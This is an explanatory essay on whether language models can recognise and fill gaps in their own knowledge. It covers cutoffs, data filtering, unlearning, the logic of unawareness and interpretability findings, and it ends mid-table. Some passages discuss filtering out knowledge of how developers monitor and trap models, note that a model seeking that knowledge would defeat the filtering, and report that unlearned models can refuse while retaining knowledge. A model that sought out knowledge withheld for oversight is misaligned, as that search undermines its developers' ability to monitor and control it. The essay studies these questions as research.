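# Whether AI systems can notice gaps in their own knowledge and act to fill them

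## What would it mean for an AI system to notice a gap in its knowledge?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Almost everything it can tell a user about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on. No body of text covers everything, so every model is ignorant of a great deal. A *knowledge gap* is a subject or fact that a system doesn't know, although a system with its general abilities normally would. For example, a model might be able to explain how enzymes work and how traits pass from parent to offspring, but be unable to explain why a doctor listens to a patient's chest because its training text included no medicine. Not knowing who delivered the post in a Danish village in 1840 wouldn't count as a gap, because nobody expects a model to know that.

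People who use these models need them to admit such gaps. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) contrasts a medical system that declines to comment on a drug interaction with one that invents a dose and states 80% confidence in it. Both would score the same on a test that counts only right answers. But developers also have a reason not to want a model to fill its gaps, because some safety proposals keep it ignorant on purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) discusses leaving out of the training text both knowledge that would help people misuse a model and knowledge that would help a model scheme against its developers, such as how they set traps for it and monitor its reasoning. A model that noticed the gap and sought out the missing knowledge would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

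### How a model comes to know things

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. They first collect text from across the internet and remove duplicates and unwanted material. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with a broad stock of information. Developers then shape how the model behaves through fine-tuning, a further round of training on more specific material, by showing it good answers in some field or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others.

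What the model learns in these stages is spread across its weights, not stored as a list of facts. *Parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from the weights without outside sources. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from in-context knowledge, which the model takes from the text in front of it. Chatbots use both. For example, the programmer Simon Willison has quoted a passage from Anthropic's standing instructions for its model Claude Opus 5 that fills a gap noticed by Anthropic, not by the model. In it, Anthropic tells the model about export controls and a suspension of access that came after its training data ended, and adds that the model knows of these events only from the notice itself.

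Developers have no list of what a model knows. Li and colleagues describe two workarounds. Some researchers assume that a model knows whatever appears in common training sources such as Wikipedia. Others ask it the same question several times and count the fact as known if enough of the answers are correct. Repeated questioning is better because models do not retain everything in their training data.

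### Four ways for knowledge to go missing

The simplest cause of a gap is that a model's training data ends at some date, called its *knowledge cutoff*. A model with a cutoff in June will have no information about a drug that regulators approve in July. Developers rarely move the cutoff of a finished model, partly because training on new text can damage its existing knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, treats this damage as a main reason why major updates are rare. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification sheet for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives one date for the end of the training data and another for the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both fall in June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they can differ because people keep writing about a month's events long after it ends. Claude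 Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic listed alongside Fable 5.1, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, so its knowledge was about a year and a half out of date when Fable 5.1 was released.

*LLMLagBench* found several models with more than one partial knowledge cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. It also found that a model may state an early cutoff while making up events from long after its training data ended.

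Rarity is a less visible cause of gaps. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that a few facts appear on the web constantly, while most rarely appear. Each appearance of a fact in training changes the model's weights slightly. The expected size of the change is proportional to how often the fact appears, and training on more common material can overwrite the changes made by a rare fact. A model can also do well in training by guessing the typical answer. For example, "peasant" is a safe guess for someone born in 18th-century France, even if the model knows nothing else about that person.

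A model can lose facts in the middle of training. *LMEnt* (2025) checked every 20,000 training steps which facts a model had acquired, and found that it kept both learning and forgetting them. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. One model may therefore learn about a disease that affects a few dozen families while another, trained on the same text, does not.

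The other two causes are deliberate. *Data filtering* means removing chosen material from the training data before training begins. Developers have already done this for some biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

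The biology model without medicine, unlike a protein model, can be asked in English whether it is missing anything. It is an idealised version of models that Rathi and Radford trained to study the removal of dangerous knowledge. Their models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to preserve biology. Their choice of what to filter determines which traces of medicine remain. They removed text about symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, the drug industry, medical devices, human physiology, infectious disease, neurology and medical genetics. They kept health-care policy, public health, psychology, pregnancy and childcare, and everyday mentions of body parts. A model trained this way would still have read about hospital budgets and nursing schools, in text that keeps referring to medicine.

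*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, describe the common recipe. The developer draws up a *forget set*, the material the model should lose, and a *retain set*, the material it should keep, and then adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

total loss = (average forget loss) + λ × (average retain loss)

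The retain loss is a penalty that grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, and the forget loss is a penalty that grows when the model fails to forget in the way the developer has specified. The number λ sets the weight of retaining relative to forgetting. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Some push the model toward answering "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, some scramble its internal representation of that material, and some reverse ordinary training so that the correct text becomes less likely.

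*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul et al., 2025) proposes that a model has successfully unlearned a fact only if it is about as uncertain of that fact as a model trained on everything else. Adding false statements alongside the true one, which the paper calls obfuscation, fails this standard because the true one is still in the model. A model that perfectly unlearned medicine would match a filtered model, meaning one that never trained on any medicine. In practice unlearning can leave remnants, so evidence about filtered models does not automatically apply to unlearned ones.

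### What counts as noticing

The word "noticing" covers three abilities: representing one's own ignorance, recognising that a gap should not be there, and having a reason to fill it. A system could have any of them without the others.

Representing ignorance is part of what researchers call *self-knowledge*, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not. The biology model might have learned from zoology that mosquitoes carry a parasite that also lives in people. It can then ask what the parasite does to people and recognise that it cannot answer, which makes the question a *known unknown*. The idea of a contraindication, a circumstance that makes a treatment unsafe for a particular patient, is more likely an *unknown unknown*, a concept the system lacks and has no question about. A system's progress in representing its ignorance can be divided into three grades, according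 to how much of the work other people do for it.

At the lowest grade of noticing, the model reacts differently when someone shows it unfamiliar material. Researchers can look for this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it reads) to see what they encode. If the biology model reads one passage on heart surgery and another on frog hearts, a probe may be able to tell from the activations which is which. But the difference it detects could reflect unfamiliarity or only the topic, and the model may not use it when answering.

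At the middle grade, the model says "I don't know" when asked something it does not know. This is called *abstention*, and it takes more than an internal signal. Şenol and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologists Nelson and Narens between monitoring (assessing what one knows) and control (acting on that assessment). A model could monitor well and still answer every question. Şenol and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' cutoffs, very obscure facts, and values they had withheld from a document supplied with the question. Across 14 models, the combined score for honesty about these limits ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did almost perfectly when the answer was in the document. Evidently, a model that can find an answer will not necessarily admit when there is none.

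A bare "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model has noticed a gap, as Gu and colleagues showed with multiple-choice questions about forgotten material. They added "I don't know" as an extra option, and some unlearned models chose it often. To test whether the models were responding to the option's meaning or its position, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When they shuffled the positions, the high rates for models unlearned by reversed training fell toward chance. Models that had learned to refuse could turn down questions and still hold much of the knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on dated facts with the share of those facts they claimed to know, and found that some models claimed to know more than they did and others less.

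At the highest grade, the model remarks unprompted that a subject is missing. For example, when asked to shorten an article on hospital budgets, the biology model might add that it seems to have read nothing about how hospitals treat patients. A question about gout would supply the missing subject, and the model would only have to judge whether it had an answer. Without the question, it has to come up with the subject itself, from material that by assumption does not contain it. Success on a benchmark of unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached this grade, because the people who write the questions already know what the model lacks.

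To recognise that a gap is out of place, a model has to compare it with the rest of its knowledge. The biology model could answer "I don't know" to a thousand medical questions and treat each as one more obscure fact, like the Danish postman. To see that something is odd, it would have to put together that nursing schools exist, that governments spend heavily on hospitals, that people must have written a great deal about what happens there, and that it can recall none of it. No single document states this conclusion, so unless a user puts the clues in the prompt, the model needs some *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing conclusions from facts that are scattered across its training data and absent from the prompt. A model with an accurate idea of its training cutoff should not find it odd that it doesn't know last month's news.

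Whether a system has any reason to fill a gap depends on what it is trying to do. An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as web search to find things out. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. If the biology model, working as an agent, has to stock a first-aid cabinet for a factory, an hour with a medical handbook would improve the result considerably. The same hour would not help it sort photographs of butterflies, however clearly it registered that it lacked medical knowledge. An agent may also look up how to treat a burn because the task requires it, as it would look up a train timetable, without ever representing its ignorance of medicine as strange.

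## Can any reasoner know that there is something it has never thought of?

It can look logically impossible to notice, unprompted, that you have never thought of a particular thing, because noticing this seems to require having the thing in mind, and then you have thought of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee that there might be such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, it would have become something she knew she didn't know about.

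Logicians and economists call never having thought of something *unawareness*. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. Economists often define it through knowledge. According to Halpern and Rêgo's *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, they count a person as aware of a proposition if she either knows it or knows that she does not know it. By this definition, a novice investor who has never heard of price-earnings ratios is unaware that a share's ratio is high, because he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it.

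### Why the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

The standard model of knowledge starts from a set of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* is the set of states in which some statement is true. In each state, an agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. Here Ω is the set of all states, K(E) is the set of states in which she knows event E, U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not".

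Dekel and colleagues first show how the model seems to allow unawareness, using a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible, the one with the man, the one with the dog and the one with nobody. He does not know that a man broke in, and he does not know that he doesn't know it, because he has not ruled out the state with the man, in which the barking would have told him. He therefore counts as unaware of the human intruder.

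The problem is that the model also makes Watson aware of being unaware of a human intruder. He is unaware of the intruder only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event in this model. Watson never knows that nobody came, but he always knows that he doesn't know it, which makes him aware of that event and so of his own unawareness. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson might know there is *something* he is unaware of, but absurd that he would be aware of exactly what it is.

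To find out whether a better model of the same type could avoid this, they set three conditions on unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: if the agent is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅, the empty set.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

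The paper then adds a fourth assumption, *necessitation*, which is common in models of knowledge. It says that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The four assumptions cannot all hold unless the agent is aware of everything.

1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
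3. By KU introspection, she knows U(E) in no state at all. "She does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, she does not know Ω. But necessitation guarantees that she does.

In one line: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Even without necessitation, if an agent who knows one event also knows every event that follows from it, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. That agent is also unaware of everything if anyone aware of a proposition knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining".

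Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the standard model. Every statement is either true or false in every state, and whether the agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The states therefore serve as both the modeller's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. But a doctor with no concept of AIDS should not be modelled as considering states that each specify whether her patient has it. Dekel and colleagues sketch a remedy that adds subjective states, in which a statement the agent has never conceived of is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a general model for several agents that allows unawareness. It has many state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and an agent considers only states whose vocabulary she has. This model satisfies all three conditions.

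Other authors doubt that the theorem rules out the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anyone who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the model, and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof imposes the three conditions in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what the agent considers possible. If KU introspection can fail in one of those states, step 3 fails. They give a three-state example in which the conditions hold in the state representing the actual situation, necessitation holds throughout, and the agent is still unaware of something.

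But Fritz and Lederman also prove their own impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in the actual state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. In the standard model, p is the same event as "p and a trivial truth", so anyone aware of p is aware of the trivial truth, and hence of the contradiction it negates. The contradiction is the same event as "the contradiction and r" for any r, so anyone aware of one thing is aware of everything.

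Fritz and Lederman reply that being "aware" of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. They argue that in the first and last senses a person can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. This doesn't work for the second sense, because anyone with the concepts for "p and q" has the concepts for p. The doctor was unaware of AIDS in that second sense, so the standard model still looks inadequate for her case.

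### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

KU introspection rules out knowing that one is unaware of a *particular* event. It does not rule out knowing that one is unaware of some event or other, but the standard model cannot express this. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) presents a logic that can, which they first introduced in 2006. The logic separates awareness from knowledge. An agent *implicitly* knows a statement if it is true in every state she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if she is also aware of it. Her awareness is represented as a list of sentences, so she can be aware of one sentence but not of another that is true in exactly the same states.

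Next they let the logic quantify over sentences, so that it can express "there is some x such that". Write A for "is aware of", X for "explicitly knows", and i for the agent. The key formula is

X_i(∃x ¬A_i x)

The formula X_i(∃x ¬A_i x) means that agent i explicitly knows that there is some fact x of which i is not aware. Moving the quantifier to the front gives ∃x X_i(¬A_i x), which means that there is a particular fact x such that i explicitly knows that i is not aware of it. In that case the agent could point to what she is missing, which is the impossible case from the puzzle.

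An agent can entertain the thought that she is unaware of something, but she cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of a particular proposition. A common assumption in this literature is that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of all the basic propositions in it. The sentence "i is not aware of p" contains p, so to know it explicitly, i would have to be aware of p, which would make the sentence false. The sentence "there is something of which i is not aware" has a variable in place of p and contains no basic propositions, so i can entertain it without having any particular concept. The assumption therefore makes every agent aware of this general sentence automatically. Halpern and Rêgo think this is too strong for many applications and offer a weaker version under which an agent may never have considered whether she is missing anything.

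An example with an investor and a broker illustrates the logic. Two facts are relevant: the NASDAQ index will probably rise tomorrow, and Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The broker is aware of both. The investor is aware only of the first, but he explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something he is not, even though he has no thought about Amazon's earnings. Similarly, a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of things that might help, but she can't list them.

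Under the usual assumptions, Halpern and Rêgo's original logic let an agent be certain that she was unaware of something, or certain that she wasn't. It could not represent an agent who was unsure, as most people are. Their later paper, *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), corrected this by giving each state its own language. An agent can then consider two states possible, one whose language contains only the propositions she is aware of and another whose language contains more.

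### Changing one's beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent who is unsure whether she has thought of everything needs a way to revise her beliefs when she discovers a possibility she had missed. Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, represents beliefs as probabilities. When someone learns that A is true, her new probability for each claim is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that A is true. This rule requires her to have already given A a probability, so it doesn't apply if she had never thought of A.

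The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013): the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient's cough comes from bronchitis, with probability 0.6, or asthma, with probability 0.4. It then occurs to her that a new medicine might be causing it, and she gives that 0.2. The two old explanations must share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

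- bronchitis: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- asthma: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Bronchitis is still one and a half times as likely as asthma. The 0.2 is the doctor's own judgement, and the rule does not determine it.

This is awareness growth by *expansion*, in which the new possibility competes with the old ones. In growth by *refinement*, an old possibility splits into finer ones, as when the doctor realises that bronchitis might be viral or bacterial. Under the rule, viral and bacterial bronchitis would then divide the 0.6 between them.

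The rule is attractive because merely thinking of a new explanation doesn't seem to be evidence for one old explanation over another, but sometimes it is. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone else then suggests that they might be planning him a surprise party. A party would explain the visit innocently, so an affair becomes less likely relative to warm friendship.

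Refinement can change the ratios too. In another of their examples, a filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language might be easy or difficult. She expects it to be easy because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely than before.

Defenders of the rule can say that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have drawn the conclusion until the difficulty of the language occurred to her. Another defence splits the change into two steps, in which the person first thinks of the new possibility, leaving the ratios fixed, and then learns something else that alters them. But nothing seems to happen between the steps that could count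 as learning. A third defence is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once a party is among the possibilities, so no old ratio has changed. This would protect the rule from nearly any counterexample, and so would leave it with very little content.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) describes a pair of cases that are harder to deal with. In the first, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower. She gives probability 0.5 each to the singer being the landlord and being Bob, the only tenant she knows of. Then she realises that there might be another tenant, and gives this, say, 0.2. It is natural to lower the other two equally, to 0.4 each. In the second case, she considers the toss of a fair coin and believes that all such coins have a lion on the tails side, so she gives 0.5 each to heads and to the lion. Then she realises that some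 coins have Stonehenge there instead, and gives Stonehenge 0.2. If she again lowers the other two equally, heads falls to 0.4 and tails, which now covers both the lion and Stonehenge, rises to 0.6, which is absurd for a fair coin. The sensible answer is 0.5 for heads, 0.3 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge.

The guest's probabilities before the discovery were the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never consciously occurred to them. A first-time visitor to a communal flat would hardly be surprised to find another tenant, while a friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes instead that a theory of how the set of possibilities changes must come before any rule for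 extending beliefs to the new set. With the coin, that would presumably mean settling that Stonehenge is a way of landing tails before assigning it a probability.

Some economists have loosened the rule while keeping its basic idea. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out states that the agent had considered possible. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who gives disease A a probability of 1/2, and diseases B and C 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, and that tests have excluded the second. If the patient splits C's quarter equally between the variants and drops the excluded eighth, the remaining 7/8 rescales to 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. Piermont lets an old ratio change only if the evidence contradicts part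 of one of the events compared. When the evidence cuts across every distinction the person had made, which Piermont likens to a paradigm shift, there is almost no limit on the change.

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, point out that a discovery can also be evidence that the discoverer is unaware of other things. Someone who believes he sees the whole situation may take a colleague's strange decisions as irrational. If he then learns of one consideration he had missed, he has reason to think the colleague had others. In their model, he already had a vague idea of such considerations, represented by *shadow propositions*, which stand in for whatever he cannot yet name.

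Together, the cases support reverse Bayesianism as a default for discoveries that have no bearing on the old comparison. Whether a discovery has any bearing is a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed theory of how to make it. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that we have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

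### A probability for "something I have not considered"

A reasoner can also prepare for discoveries by reserving some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something I have not considered". The doctor could have started with 0.48 for bronchitis, 0.32 for asthma and 0.2 for the catch-all. When the medicine occurred to her, she might have refined the catch-all by moving 0.15 of its 0.2 to the medicine and keeping 0.05 in reserve, leaving the probabilities of bronchitis and asthma unchanged. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends this approach against the charge that catch-all hypotheses are defective, and argues that ordinary Bayesianism can therefore accommodate growing awareness. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to do without a catch-all, and treat growth in awareness as replacing one whole set of possibilities with another.

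A catch-all is awkward to use because it predicts nothing in particular. To update on a blood test, the doctor needs to know how likely the result would be under each hypothesis. She can estimate this for asthma, but not for "something I have not considered". It is also unclear how much probability to reserve. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, offers an answer to this second problem, drawing on statistical work about the discovery of new species. The reasoner looks at how often she has been surprised before. After T observations, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is

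(α × number of new kinds so far + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly a beetle collector expected new species at the start, and α how much finding them raises her expectation of finding more. If α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and she has examined nine beetles from five species, the probability that the tenth will be a new species is (2.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.35. If all nine belonged to one species, it is (0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.15. Under this formula, the known species keep their relative probabilities whenever a new one is found, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

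The formula applies when every observation comes about in the same way. Suppose an assistant removes all the beetles of one family before the collector sees the tray. Her record will contain few surprises, and she will rightly expect few in tomorrow's tray, but she cannot tell from the record that a family is missing. To suspect that, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as catalogue entries for beetles that never arrive.

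Halpern and Rêgo's logic shows that the suspicion is coherent, but not when it is justified. To know that she is missing something, the collector must rule out every state in which her vocabulary is complete. Her evidence has to be indirect, because a specimen of the missing family would make her aware of that family. The family doctor's evidence is that oncologists exist and train for years. For the biology model without medicine, it would be the repeated mentions of hospitals and nursing schools in its training text.

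## Do language models carry an internal signal of what they do not know?

A language model can report a gap in its knowledge only if its computations change when the knowledge is missing. Researchers have found such a change in ordinary models, without deliberately removing any knowledge first. The signal mostly tracks whether the model recognises the subject of a question, so it detects gaps better for obscure subjects than for famous ones. A model may also have the signal but never act on it.

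### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any fine-tuning. They first tested *calibration*, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size, but it got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

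Calibration doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 40 answers are wrong. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This model would score 0.5, which is no better than chance. A perfect score is 1.

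Kadavath and colleagues tested two forms of self-assessment. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. Large models did this fairly well when the prompt included a few worked examples, and better when they first saw several of their other attempts at the same question. In the second, the researchers trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it knew the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They defined the correct value as the share of the model's repeated attempts at the question that succeeded.

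After training only on trivia questions, the models could still distinguish, to a significant extent, the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems they could solve from the ones they couldn't. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK), the models' estimated probability that they know the answer, also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a math problem, although the training had included neither.

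Some of these results might arise because the models have learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones they can answer themselves. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the effect was small.

The distinction matters for knowledge gaps because an estimate of general difficulty goes wrong there. For example, "Why does a doctor listen to a patient's chest?" is an easy question, so a model that knew biology but not medicine would wrongly predict that it could answer if it judged the question by its difficulty.

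### How familiarity switches off "I can't answer"

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then analysed the models' activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks them down into a small number of active "directions", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

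In the middle layers of the models, one direction was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. Both worked across all four types of entity. The "unknown" direction was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". It was also active more often on a set of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by *steering* it, which means adding a direction to its activations as it runs. They asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly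 overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The researchers found the directions in the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline questions it can't answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a signal that was already there.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the signal leads to a refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with *features*, which, like Ferrando's directions, are patterns of activity that often stand for one concept. Their account has four steps:

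1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both of these groups.
4. Once they are suppressed, features related to the topic determine the answer.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku suppressed its default of declining to answer and said "basketball". Nothing suppressed that default for Michael Batkin, a made-up name, so the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named sports for Batkin more or less at random, including chess. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence it was given and said that Batkin plays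 pickleball.

This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but does not know the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, enough to suppress the default of declining. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name was less familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that once the model has settled on answering, it produces something plausible.

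The account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from their tracing method on only about a quarter of prompts, and they had to change the features a great deal to alter the model's behaviour. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But Ferrando found overlapping results in different models with a different method, so the main idea is fairly secure.

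If the biology model without medicine worked the same way, it would be especially prone to misfires. Its familiarity with the word "hospital" might be enough to suppress the default on a question about what happens in an operating theatre.

### The signal tracks recall, not truth

The Karpathy mistake belongs to a wider class of errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's 7B model to complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds.

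Some errors come from a strong but misleading association. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. Other errors have little to do with the subject. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace, because Portland is a plausible city. To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association.

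Methods that try to detect errors from a model's internal states identified Llama 3's unconnected errors with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. On its association errors they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, in some cases no better than chance. Models trained to refuse learned to decline 82% of the questions on which they had made unconnected errors, but only 33% of those on which they had made association errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. The wrong answer "Chicago" involves as much recall as the correct answer, "Honolulu", would.

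Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting method partly builds in this result, because it defines association errors by their dependence on the subject's name, and correct answers also depend on the name. But they also disrupted parts of the computation that the sorting had not used, and again found that correct answers and association errors behaved alike.

Association errors made up about 16% of Llama 3's mistakes, but their share was much higher for well-known subjects. For the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, the model made unconnected errors on 94% of questions and association errors on only 1%. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly a third of the errors about famous subjects were association errors, which are hard to detect.

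A recall signal can help a model notice its own ignorance when it knows nothing about a subject. The signal is much less useful when the model knows a lot about the subject but lacks one fact, because related facts lead it to a wrong answer with the same internal signs as a right one.

### A model that never learned to say "I don't know"

If the signal is present before fine-tuning, a model might learn to express it from ordinary text alone. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* by training a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language from antiquity to the early 20th century. The training text contained 1.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with no English letters or Arabic numerals. The model had no fine-tuning, so nobody had taught it to admit ignorance.

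The researchers measured the model's internal uncertainty by its *perplexity*, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Familiar text has low perplexity.

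Chen and colleagues wrote three sets of 92 short historical prompts. The first described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described events that never happened, such as a Tang emperor ordering an invasion of the Arab Empire. The third added an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying in addition to passing the imperial examination, which he really did pass.

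| Prompts | Average perplexity | Compared with real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 31.3 | 1 |
| Invented events | 74.7 | 2.39 times higher |
| Real events with an invented act | 132.8 | 4.24 times higher |

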